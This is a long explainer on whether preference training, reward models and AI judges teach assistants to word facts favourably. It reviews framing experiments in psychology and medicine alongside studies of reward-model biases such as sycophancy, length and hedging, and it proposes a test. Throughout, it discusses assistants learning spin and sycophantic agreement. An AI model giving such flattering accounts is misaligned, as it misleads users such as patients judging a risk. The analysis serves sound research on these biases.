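# Preference training and favourable framing: whether human ratings teach AI assistants to put facts in their best light

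## What a frame is and how assistants are trained on ratings

People can usually state the same fact in more than one way, and the wording can change how others judge it. Psychologists call each wording a frame. Companies that build AI assistants train them to give answers that people or other models rate highly. This is called preference training. If raters prefer the kinder wording of a fact, training on their ratings could teach an assistant to use that wording by habit, though nobody asked for it.

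Consider an operation. Of every 100 patients who have it, 90 recover without a serious complication and 10 have one. A patient asks an assistant how risky it is, and the answer can give the figure in three ways:

- The favourable frame names the good outcome: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication."
- The unfavourable frame names the bad one: "10 in 100 patients have a serious complication."
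- A two-sided statement gives both: "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication, and 10 have one."

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call two frames logically equivalent if the truth of one entails the truth of the other. For example, an 85% survival rate and a 15% mortality rate are either both true or both false. The operation's two frames are equivalent only because every patient falls into exactly one of the two groups. If a few patients were missing from the records, "90 recovered" would no longer imply "10 had a complication".

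For two frames to be equivalent, readers also have to take the numbers as exact. Mandel argued in 2014 that people take a statement that a health programme will save 200 lives to mean at least 200, which would mean that many textbook pairs of frames are not equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues give the objection limited weight, partly because the same effects appear in gambles for money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading.

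A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by switching between logically equivalent frames. When the frames describe a single figure, like the operation's, people tend to judge more kindly under the favourable frame. Sher and McKenzie describe this shift as robust in *Framing Effects*.

### Wording, omission and falsehood

Choosing a frame is easily confused with omitting an important fact or stating a falsehood. Suppose that 30 in 100 patients over 75 have a serious complication after the same operation. If an assistant tells a patient of 50, to whom the general figure applies, that "90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication", it only chooses a frame. If it gives the same reply to a patient who has said she is 80, it omits the fact that matters most to her. The reply "95 in 100 recover" would be false.

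A careful reader who is told that 90 out of 100 people recover can subtract to find that 10 have a complication. If the answer omits the figure for people over 75, the reader can't work it out from the figures given. If the recovery figure is false, subtracting it from 100 gives the wrong risk. Framing and omission also need different remedies. Stating that 90 recover and 10 have a complication corrects the framing, but it tells an 80-year-old nothing more about her own risk.

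Spin means true statements that someone has worded or selected so that the matter looks better than a full account would make it look. It takes in flattering frames and flattering omissions, and it stops short of falsehood. (Paltering, a neighbouring term, means misleading someone with true statements, usually by leaving out what matters.)

A fact-checker who checks only whether each sentence in an answer is true will miss both sorts of spin. Equivalent frames are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they have to get the same mark. An omission leaves no sentence to mark, though the checker could catch it by comparing the answer with a list of facts that a good answer needs. A tendency to favour one kind of frame is harder to catch. A single "90 in 100 recover" doesn't prove a habit, so the checker would have to look across many answers.

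Sher and McKenzie argue that the choice between logically equivalent frames matters because such frames often carry different information, since speakers do not pick them at random. In their 2006 experiment, as recounted by McKenzie and colleagues, participants read about a research team that was either remarkably impressive or remarkably unimpressive and then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to give the number of successes when the team was impressive. A listener who hears about successes therefore learns something about the speaker's opinion of the team.

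A surgeon who says "90 recover" may likewise be signalling that this operation does better than most, so the favourable frame is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem if an assistant uses it for good and bad operations alike, because the wording still reads like a mild recommendation but no longer depends on how good the operation is. However, the speakers in the experiment were human, and patients may read less into a machine's choice of words.

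### How preference training works

An assistant starts as a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of web text to predict what comes next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the three-stage training recipe that was standard around the launch of ChatGPT.

The developer first trains the base model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them written by people. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. It presumably also gives the model its first habits of framing as an assistant, since whoever wrote the examples had to choose how to word every figure.

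Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model this recipe comes from, used 33,000 prompts for this step. The developer adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. The reward model often begins as a copy of the fine-tuned assistant with one new layer on top.

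In the last stage, the developer trains the assistant, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and that the penalty keeps the policy near such text. Because the score covers the whole answer, a high score for an answer about the operation doesn't show whether it came from the clear explanation, the friendly tone or the words "90 recover".

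Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The objective is the same, including the penalty. The reward is implicit, and anyone with both models can calculate it from how much more likely the trained policy makes an answer than the starting model did. A preference for kind wording in the ratings can therefore get into a DPO model too. An investigator looking for it has to test the policy, because there is no separate reward model to test.

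All of this depends on a rater's choice, which contains very little information. Lambert points out that the rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the alternative shown; both may be correct, or both wrong. In some early work, including Anthropic's, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not record a tie. The developers then reduced the eight points to a choice between A and B. A rater who saw two equally accurate answers about the operation, one in each frame, would still have to prefer one.

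Lambert also lists rater biases that can pass into the finished model. Raters give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and they reward answers that agree with or flatter them. He attributes the preference for agreement to human tendencies that developers rarely think to cover in the raters' instructions. If raters also prefer favourable frames, that would be another bias of this kind.

Training recipes have become more complex since InstructGPT. Tülu 3, whose recipe is fully documented, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, checkable problems made up far more of the training, and preference reward models were added near the end to refine its answers. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models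 and distil them into one; Kimi K3 had nine specialists. The developers of the most complex models do not publish the full details. So when a released assistant writes "90 recover", the wording could come from the web text, the example answers, a specialist or the ratings. To begin separating these sources, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

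Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that feedback from AI models became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. He estimates that a human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, and one from a model less than a cent. The leading laboratories still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI ratings behind the latest models. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes pipelines that send hard or sensitive cases to people and leave the bulk of the work to AI. An AI judge may also grade answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt.

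Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from those early debates, that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is consistent but more biased. An AI judge that leaned towards favourable frames would presumably do so consistently, whereas human raters might disagree with one another. The judge is usually a general assistant that has itself been through preference training, so it may have picked up any such lean from earlier human raters.

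### Four claims in a chain

The hypothesis that preference training teaches assistants to put facts in their best light needs four things to be true:

1. Raters, human or AI, favour an answer because of its frame.
2. The reward model learns this preference.
3. The policy shifts its frame choice as a result.
4. Users who read the favourable frame decide differently from how they would have decided otherwise.

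DPO trains the policy directly on the ratings, without a reward model, but the rest still applies. Any one of the claims can be false even if the others are true.

Raters may not care about the frame. Two real answers usually also differ in length, accuracy and tone, and any of these could outweigh a small difference in how one figure is worded. Some raters may even rate "90 recover" lower because it sounds like salesmanship.

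Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also question whether many ratings on value-laden or unfamiliar questions express a stable preference at all. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency could count for or against the framing hypothesis. Random answers would obscure any preference between frames, but the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and collecting more ratings does not average out a lean. They name framing effects among the artefacts that reward models may learn, though they include the wording of the question to the rater as well as the wording of the answers.

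A reward model may fail to learn a preference that raters have. Pairs of answers that differ almost only in frame are probably rare in ordinary data, so the reward model may instead learn to favour something that often accompanies the favourable frame, such as a cheerful tone. It would then give cheerful answers high scores but score a dry "90 recover" and a dry "10 have a complication" about the same.

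Even when the reward model favours one frame, training on ratings may hardly change how often the policy uses it. The penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point, or the fine-tuned model may already have used the favourable frame nearly every time. In the second case, the patient still reads the favourable frame, but training on ratings did not cause it.

The patient may work out the other figure herself, ask a follow-up question, or have made up her mind before she typed anything. The frame may also change how she feels about the operation without changing her decision. If it does change her decision, it does so whether the wording came from ratings, web text or a surgeon's leaflet. An experiment in which patients choose differently after reading "90 recover" is therefore no evidence about training. We also can't infer how patients will respond from a reward model that scores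 favourable wording higher.

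## How equivalent wording changes people's judgements

In one of the best-known studies of framing, *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". They rated the "lean" beef as better tasting and less greasy, though both labels describe the same meat. Psychologists call this attribute framing because the wording presents a single property either positively or negatively.

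The gap between the labels narrowed when people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgement is a weighted average of the information the person has. Suppose the label alone shifts a rating by two points, and a taster weights the taste three times as heavily as the label. The label then carries a quarter of the total weight, so it shifts the rating by half a point.

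The same shift occurs in judgements about research funding and medicine. In a 1989 study that McKenzie and colleagues recount, people acting as research supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Peng, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, gave 500 undergraduates one of five medical problems, including a description of how well a drug works, and found a framing effect in all five.

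### Survival, mortality and surgery

A 2003 systematic review by Moxey and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures than when they read mortality figures (relative risk 1.51, 95% CI 1.39 to 1.64). If 40 in 100 readers of the mortality figures chose surgery, about 60 in 100 readers of the survival figures would. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) summarise the review in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*. They note that the estimate comes from five comparisons in four studies, and that the review found smaller framing effects in studies with a lower risk of bias and in studies of actual decisions.

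A choice between treatments is also more complicated than a label on beef, because the experimenter can put every option in the same frame. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports an experiment in which surgery offered a lower chance of surviving the treatment itself but a higher chance of being alive after five years. Survival wording makes both treatments sound better, but it seems to help surgery in particular by making the early danger less vivid.

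Some people in that experiment saw both the survival and the mortality figures. They leaned towards surgery more than people who saw only mortality figures, and so did people who saw only survival figures. In an experiment covered by the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, readers of the unfavourable frame likewise found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did readers of either the favourable frame or a mixture of the two. In these two experiments, a two-sided statement worked more like the favourable frame, so giving both sides may not lead to judgements halfway between those produced by each frame alone.

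### Trials that found no effect, or the reverse

The picture gets weaker when reviewers pool the health studies. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, a review from the organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covers 35 studies with 16,342 participants, from searches that ended in October 2007. Some of those studies concern goal framing, which contrasts the gains from doing something with the losses from not doing it. For attribute framing, the reviewers report these differences, in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that the favourable frame had the larger effect:

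| Outcome | Studies | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived effectiveness | 2 | 0.36 (−0.13 to 0.85) |
| Persuasiveness | 11 | 0.07 (−0.23 to 0.37) |
| Behaviour | 1 | 0.09 (−0.14 to 0.31) |

All three intervals include zero. The interval for perceived effectiveness also includes a large effect, so the evidence from two studies is inconclusive. The reviewers conclude that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what health consumers do. Results varied between studies for reasons the reviewers couldn't identify, and they suggest that the effect may appear only under particular conditions.

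A later randomised trial found no effect of framing even on opinions. Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020), in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, gave 91 first-year medical students in Split, Croatia, three short summaries of medical reviews. One group read results in the form "effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the other read them in the form "ineffective for 6 out of 10". After each summary, the students rated from 1 to 10 how effective the treatment was, whether they would want their doctor to offer it, and how ready they were to use it.

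The frame made no reliable difference to any of these. Perceived effectiveness, added up over the three summaries, averaged 15.8 out of 30 in the favourable frame and 17.3 in the unfavourable one, the opposite of the usual framing effect. Although the trial had only 91 students, the confidence interval is narrow enough to suggest that the favourable frame raised this total by about a third of a point at most. For readiness to use the treatment, the limit is about 1.4 points, or less than half a point per summary.

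Carling and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a smaller share of people chose a medication when its effect was framed favourably. They recruited 1,528 adults through a Norwegian television programme and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man who has just learned that he has high blood pressure. Of 1,000 such men, 70 develop cardiovascular disease within ten years without medication and 56 with it. Some participants saw those figures, and others saw the number who avoid the disease, 930 without medication and 944 with it. In the favourable frame 55.9% chose the medication, compared with 66.4% in the unfavourable frame.

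The researchers suggest that the step from 70 to 56 looks bigger than the step from 930 to 944, though both are 14 people. Put another way, the favourable frame makes both the pill and the alternative look better, because "930 in 1,000 escape the disease" is a favourable description of doing nothing. If so, the trial doesn't contradict the beef studies, where there was only one thing to describe favourably. But it also means that nobody can predict which way a decision will move just from knowing that an answer used favourable wording.

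### Why the results differ

The Croatian null result is the harder one to explain, because a very similar question has produced a large effect. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) asked American adults online to rate the effectiveness of a new treatment for a rare disease. Those told that 85% of patients survive at least five years rated it about 2.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those told that 15% die within five years.

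The American scenario was a few sentences long and gave a single figure for how well the treatment worked, while the Croatian summaries ran to four paragraphs, with figures on benefits and side effects and a section on the quality of the evidence. In Levin and Gaeth's averaging model, each extra piece of information reduces the weight of the frame. Buljan and colleagues also edited the summaries to match in emotional tone, which would have removed some of the cheerful or gloomy language that tends to accompany a frame in ordinary writing. These are plausible reasons for a smaller effect, but the trial didn't test a shorter version of the summaries, so we can't tell whether length or extra content was the cause.

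The readers also differed, as the Croatian students were good with numbers and had a median score of five on a five-question numeracy test. A reader who easily converts "effective for 4 out of 10" into "ineffective for 6 out of 10" has in a sense seen both frames. Medical expertise is a less convincing explanation, since these were first-year students. Leong and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which framing swayed practising physicians, though those studies used bare hypothetical cases that gave the physicians little chance to apply their knowledge.

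A success rate below half can't be enough to remove the effect, even though "effective for 4 out of 10" is hardly flattering. Leong and colleagues found a strong effect with a basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots.

### Association

The older explanation is that favourable wording brings favourable associations to mind. Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, found that people had more favourable associations with buying ground beef when its description gave the "percent lean" than when it gave the "percent fat". He suggested that the wording affects people's judgements through these associations. According to query theory, a related idea, people search their memories in sequence and tend to retrieve more in the first search than in the next. Someone who reads "lean" looks first for reasons to like the beef, so those reasons have the advantage.

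If either explanation is right, the shift looks like an error, because the word "lean" on the packet doesn't make the meat any leaner. Under a principle that economists and psychologists call description invariance, two equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. In *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie recount Tversky and Kahneman's argument that any theory of rational choice must include this principle, so people's sensitivity to frames shows that no such theory describes how they actually choose.

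### Information leakage

Sher and McKenzie think this argument is hasty, because speakers do not choose frames at random. Two logically equivalent frames are also information equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the judgement. People tend to mention whichever quantity is higher than they expected, so their wording "leaks" their expectations.

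The standard example is a half-full cup. McKenzie and colleagues describe how people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. Listeners who are told that a glass is "half empty" also tend to infer that it started full. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full, and then had to put one of them on the edge of the table. Those asked for the "half-empty" cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. They didn't know what the experiment was about, so they were probably not just guessing what the researchers wanted.

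The same thing happens with medical figures. When a new treatment was described as having a "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate", readers were more likely to infer that the old treatment saved fewer people. That inference is reasonable and gives them a good reason to rate the new treatment more highly.

None of this proves that the inference causes the higher rating. Leong and colleagues tested that link with 414 students and the basketball player. The experiment had three parts:

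- One set of students read that the player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots and rated his value to the team. The averages were 4.93 and 3.42 out of 10, a normal framing effect.
- Another set read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player performs. Readers of "made" put the typical player at 42% of shots made, and readers of "missed" put him at 49%.
- A last set read a two-sided statement of the player's record, together with one of those estimates as background. They rated the player at 5.50 if the estimate came from a reader of "made", and at 4.46 if it came from a reader of "missed".

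The students in the last set all read the same description of the player, yet their ratings reproduced the framing effect. The inference can therefore shift ratings even when the wording stays the same. This shift was smaller, at 0.40 standard deviations against 0.81, so association with the positive or negative word may also contribute, although the difference between the two shifts was not statistically significant. The effect of the inference only just reached significance, and it was no longer significant when the researchers put back eight students whom they had excluded for giving the player's own figure as the typical one.

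A second experiment, with 364 adults, looked at people who did not need to infer anything from the wording. Someone who follows professional basketball knows that making 60% of free throws is poor, however a scout words it. The fitted framing effect was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz, and 0.56 for those who got every question right. The same basketball experts were swayed as easily as everyone else by the wording used for the medical treatment. Knowing about basketball seems unlikely to stop "made" from sounding nicer than "missed", so this result favours leakage over association. However, an unplanned analysis complicates this interpretation because the pattern held for women, while men showed no framing effect on the player at any level of knowledge.

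If leakage is the main cause, an easy remedy is to tell the patient how the operation's complication rate compares with that of the alternatives. She then has less reason to read anything into the words "90 recover". A two-sided statement alone wouldn't give her that comparison. The leakage account also assumes that speakers choose frames because of what they know, which wouldn't be true of a speaker who chose them for approval.

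### Recent work on whether the shift is a mistake

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who are better at inferring a writer's beliefs from wording are more or less open to framing. Their 1,593 participants read equal-sounding comparisons such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which implicitly treats boys as the standard, or the same sentence with the groups swapped. They then said which group was naturally better at maths. A separate test measured how well they could infer a writer's beliefs from such sentences.

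Participants who followed the hint had scored higher on that test. If framing effects came from careless reading, they should have scored lower. But some readers noticed the hint and rejected it. Participants who said the comparison had influenced their judgement showed weaker framing effects than the others when the sentence fitted a stereotype, but about the same effects when it compared children from Montana and Wyoming. Holmes and colleagues admit that their evidence that readers deliberately discounted the hint is indirect. Because they studied word order, their results apply to percentages only by analogy.

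McKenzie and colleagues asked people whether it is a mistake to be swayed by equivalent wording. They describe these experiments as still in preparation for publication. In one, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought it was in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence her. Arguments for and against this view made no significant difference. In another, participants rated the same beef twice in a row, described once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat", and 45% gave two different ratings. When the researchers pointed out that the descriptions were equivalent, only 15% of participants changed their answers.

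This casts some doubt on Kahneman's claim that people who are swayed by framing wish they weren't. It doesn't show that these people are right, and the researchers warn that the results may depend on how they worded the arguments.

They have a further defence of framing effects that doesn't depend on leakage. Many people's preferences are imprecise. Somebody who values a hat at between $10 and $20 has no settled view on whether to pay $15, so if a favourable description leads her to buy it, she hasn't acted against her own values. The same could be true of a patient who is torn about an operation. Such a patient wouldn't be irrational, but the defence is less reassuring about whoever wrote the description, because the wording would have decided her choice. An assistant that always used the favourable frame would push many undecided people the same way.

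### Judging the operation and judging the answer

In all of these experiments, people judged the thing described, whether they rated the beef, put a price on the basketball player or decided about the pill. A rater who helps to train an assistant judges the answer instead. A patient who reads that "90 in 100 recover" can think better of the operation without thinking any better of the answer containing that figure.

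A rater who cares about clarity might even prefer the wording that makes the operation sound worse. In the one study of understanding that Cochrane's reviewers found for attribute framing, people understood the unfavourable frame better, by 0.58 standard deviations, although the reviewers rate this evidence as low in quality. Buljan and colleagues did ask readers how much they liked a way of presenting results, but in a second trial that compared percentages with frequencies such as "4 out of 10".

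Preference raters usually see two answers side by side, while most framing experiments show each person only one frame. In the beef experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, where everyone saw both frames, 55% gave the meat the same rating each time. Preference raters who see both frames may also ignore the difference, but researchers can only find out by collecting ratings of AI assistants' answers.

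## Whether raters and reward models favour the favourable frame

The simplest way to test whether raters favour a frame is to have them choose between two answers that differ only in framing. Both answers would explain an operation in the same words, except that one would say that 90 in 100 patients recover without a serious complication and the other that 10 in 100 have one. If the answers appeared in random order and raters picked the favourable one well over half the time, the framing would have to be the reason. A brief search found no published study that gives raters this choice. The nearest studies change something else in the text or ask for a different judgement, so they provide only indirect evidence.

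### How to run the missing experiment

The experiment needs a third, two-sided answer that gives both figures. Raters would then make three comparisons, which could come out as follows:

- If the favourable answer beats the unfavourable one, raters lean towards the good outcome.
- If the two-sided answer beats the favourable one, raters want to hear about the complications as well.
- If the two-sided answer beats the unfavourable one, they want to hear about the recoveries as well.

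If the two-sided answer beat both one-sided answers by the same margin, that would suggest that raters reward completeness, whichever figure it adds. But the two-sided answer is also the longest of the three, so raters might be rewarding length instead. A researcher could check this by adding a fourth answer that states one frame twice in different words.

The favourable sentence also contains the larger number, which some raters may like for its own sake. The experiment should also include treatments that help only, say, 30 in 100 people, so that the favourable frame has the smaller number. Raters may also prefer the figure that directly answers the patient's question, which is the complication figure if she asks how risky the operation is and the recovery figure if she asks how safe it is. Raters should therefore see each question equally often.

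Many raters would probably see no difference between the answers, and a tie option would show how many. Some developers have not allowed ties, so it would be worth running the experiment both with and without that option.

A small preference takes many ratings to detect. If raters chose the favourable answer 55% of the time, a researcher would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level. A 60% preference would require just under 200.

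Inconsistent raters push these numbers up. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of AI answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this if each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If raters were equally inconsistent about the operation, a true 60% preference for the favourable answer would show up as only 56%.

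The participants were especially inconsistent when they called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. This was sensible for their purpose, but hardly anyone would call "90 recover" much better than "10 have a complication", so a developer who filtered training data the same way would discard most choices that rested on the frame alone.

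### What human raters have judged

In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person rated two wordings of each of two requests. One request was about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, and its wordings differed in how the user described their interest in security. The average rating shifted significantly between wordings for one of the two requests (p = 0.025), and by a smaller, non-significant amount for the other.

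The survey's other figures are hard to reconcile. The average shift was 17.7 points, yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, ever rated two wordings of a request 15 or more points apart. If the other thirteen had shifted by five points on average, those two would have needed to shift by about 100 points, more than the scale allows.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a larger set of harm ratings, in which 90 people had rated both wordings of the app request. About 22% of them rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences almost cancelled out. For two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, because the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction.

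The reactor result is more worrying for training, because collecting more ratings would not average out a bias that raters share. However, the two reactor requests are not strictly logically equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and a single researcher judged that they amounted to the same thing. None of the pairs contrasts a good outcome with a bad one, and participants rated how harmful a request was rather than choosing the better answer.

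Hosking and colleagues studied ratings of the answers themselves in 2023 and found that raters noticed fewer errors when an answer had an assertive tone, so tone can affect how accurate people think an answer is. But "90 recover" and "10 have a complication" are equally assertive, as both state a figure without hedging. The finding would apply to frames only if raters were as forgiving of pleasant wording as they are of confident wording.

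### How counterfactual pairs expose a bias

Reward models are easier to study than raters because researchers can run them on thousands of answers. Ordinary answers differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one feature, so researchers make counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, by which they mean excessive agreement with the user. Their method has five steps:

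1. A language model rewrites an answer to add more of the feature.
2. The model rewrites the result to take the feature out again. Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its habits of style should not separate them.
3. The reward model scores each version.
4. The researchers count how often the version with more of the feature scores higher. They call this share the skew.
5. People choose between the same two versions, and the researchers count how often the reward model disagrees with the majority. They call this the miscalibration rate.

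For frames, a short program could swap one sentence for the other, so the rewriter would be unnecessary. Writing *r* for the score, the skew towards the favourable frame would be:

skew = (number of pairs where *r*(favourable) > *r*(unfavourable)) ÷ (number of pairs)

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include framing among their five features, but their results show how far a reward model can depart from human choices. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of ratings, and three general assistants used as judges. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

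The researchers then looked for the source of these biases in a sample of 2,500 training examples. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A frame might have a similarly modest effect. In the controlled pairs, however, the trained reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

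Part of the exaggeration may come from the way skew is calculated. Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose raters choose the favourable frame 55% of the time, whatever the operation. A reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would score that frame about 0.2 points higher, the gap that corresponds to a 55% probability. The gap is small, but it has the same sign in every pair, so the skew is 100%. Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap as well as the skew.

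A reward model can also choose one kind of answer as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. In the sycophancy pairs, the reward models picked the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. So even if a reward model and a group of raters both chose the favourable frame 60% of the time, the model might not have learned when people prefer that frame.

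Ties would distort the results more for frames than they did for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues let people answer "Tie", but their formula measures the share of all pairs in which the majority preferred the version with more of the feature. Suppose the majority chose "Tie" on 60 of 100 frame pairs, the favourable frame on 20 and the other frame on 20. The formula would put the preference for the favourable frame at 20%, which looks like a strong dislike even though people favoured neither frame overall.

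### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used similar comparisons to test five reward models, including the leader of the public ranking RewardBench 2, and found that several known biases persist. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

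The penalty for uncertainty could lead a reward model to prefer favourable frames if the model scores any mention of complications as hedging. But "10 in 100 patients have a serious complication" states a definite rate, so the penalty may not apply to it.

Results for length show that a reward model's bias can run in either direction. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school maths problems with correct ones, some concise and some padded. An older reward model favoured padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised long solutions and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Trying to remove a preference for favourable frames could likewise produce a preference for gloomy ones, so each new reward model would need its own test.

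A reward model should score a right answer to a maths problem above a wrong one, even if the wrong one is longer. It is harder to say how an unbiased reward model would score two frames of the same fact, since both are true. Equal scores seem the natural target, unless the choice of frame conveys information, as Sher and McKenzie argue. In that case, a reward model might reasonably score "90 recover" higher for unusually safe operations and "10 have a complication" higher for unusually dangerous ones.

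### Positive words and the wording of the question

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested how ten publicly available reward models score positive and negative words. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 entries for some models and 256,000 for others. They then compared the scores with expert ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

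Positive words scored higher, as they should for that question. The scores also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. In nine of the ten models, the same happened when the question asked for the "best" thing ever. When it asked for the "worst", negative words scored higher, and on average the models distinguished more finely among those, though this reversal appeared in only five of the ten models.

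These reward models' scores depend heavily on what the user asked, so the models don't always favour positive words. If this carries over to full answers, "90 recover" might score higher when a patient asks how safe the operation is, and "10 have a complication" when she asks how risky it is. A researcher who used only the first question could conclude that a model favours good news when it actually favours relevant answers.

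When Christian and colleagues searched for longer, high-scoring answers to the "worst thing" question, they found that answers stressing how subjective the question is did especially well. They suggest that this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate. An assistant trained against such a reward model might answer a question about risk evasively, by being vague or omitting facts, but this needn't affect which of two exact figures it gives. The study also can't show how a reward model would treat equivalent frames, because one-word answers like "love" and "bliss" don't state the same fact in different ways.

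A reward model's preference for the favourable frame could come from its base model rather than from raters. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tended to rank words more alike, and that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. Both findings suggest that reward models keep some of what their base models learned from web text. If web text usually reports operations by their success rates, a reward model might favour "90 recover" because it is the usual wording. Training reward models from several base models on the same ratings would help test this, since a preference that came from the ratings should appear in all of them.

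### AI judges

Developers now get many of their ratings from AI judges, and some evidence suggests that framing can sway a language model's opinion of the thing described. *CBEval* (2024) asked a model which of two stocks to invest in. The model's choice shifted depending on whether one stock was described as making a profit 70% of the time or a loss 30% of the time. (The two descriptions are equivalent only if the stock never breaks even.) But as with people, a frame that improves a model's opinion of the stock may not improve its rating of the answer that used the frame.

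The framing test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) would be easy to adapt for a judge. In the test, a model reads a percentage, given either as the value *v* of some measure or as 1 − *v* of the opposite measure, and gives an evaluation on a seven-point scale. A researcher would instead put the percentage inside an assistant's answer and ask the model to grade it.

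Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compared how people and models judge reframed sentences. They built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 sentences in Amazon reviews, half of them positive and half negative. GPT-4 then added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each one. For instance, a complaint about wasted money was given the ending "but it was a valuable lesson". Five people and eleven models labelled each new sentence as positive or negative overall.

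The models' labels correlated with the people's at 0.52 or higher. For people and for every model except GPT-4o, a cheerful clause reversed the sentiment of a complaint more often than a gloomy clause reversed the sentiment of praise. This may be partly because the cheerful clauses GPT-4 wrote were more forceful than the gloomy ones.

WildFrame's added clauses contain new information, so the sentences with and without them are closer to spin by selection than to equivalent frames. An assistant describing the operation might write that "10 in 100 patients have a serious complication, but surgeons can treat most of them". WildFrame's results give some reason to expect that people and AI judges would both read this as better news than the figure alone. But the task was to label sentiment, so the results are not evidence that either would rate the answer more highly.

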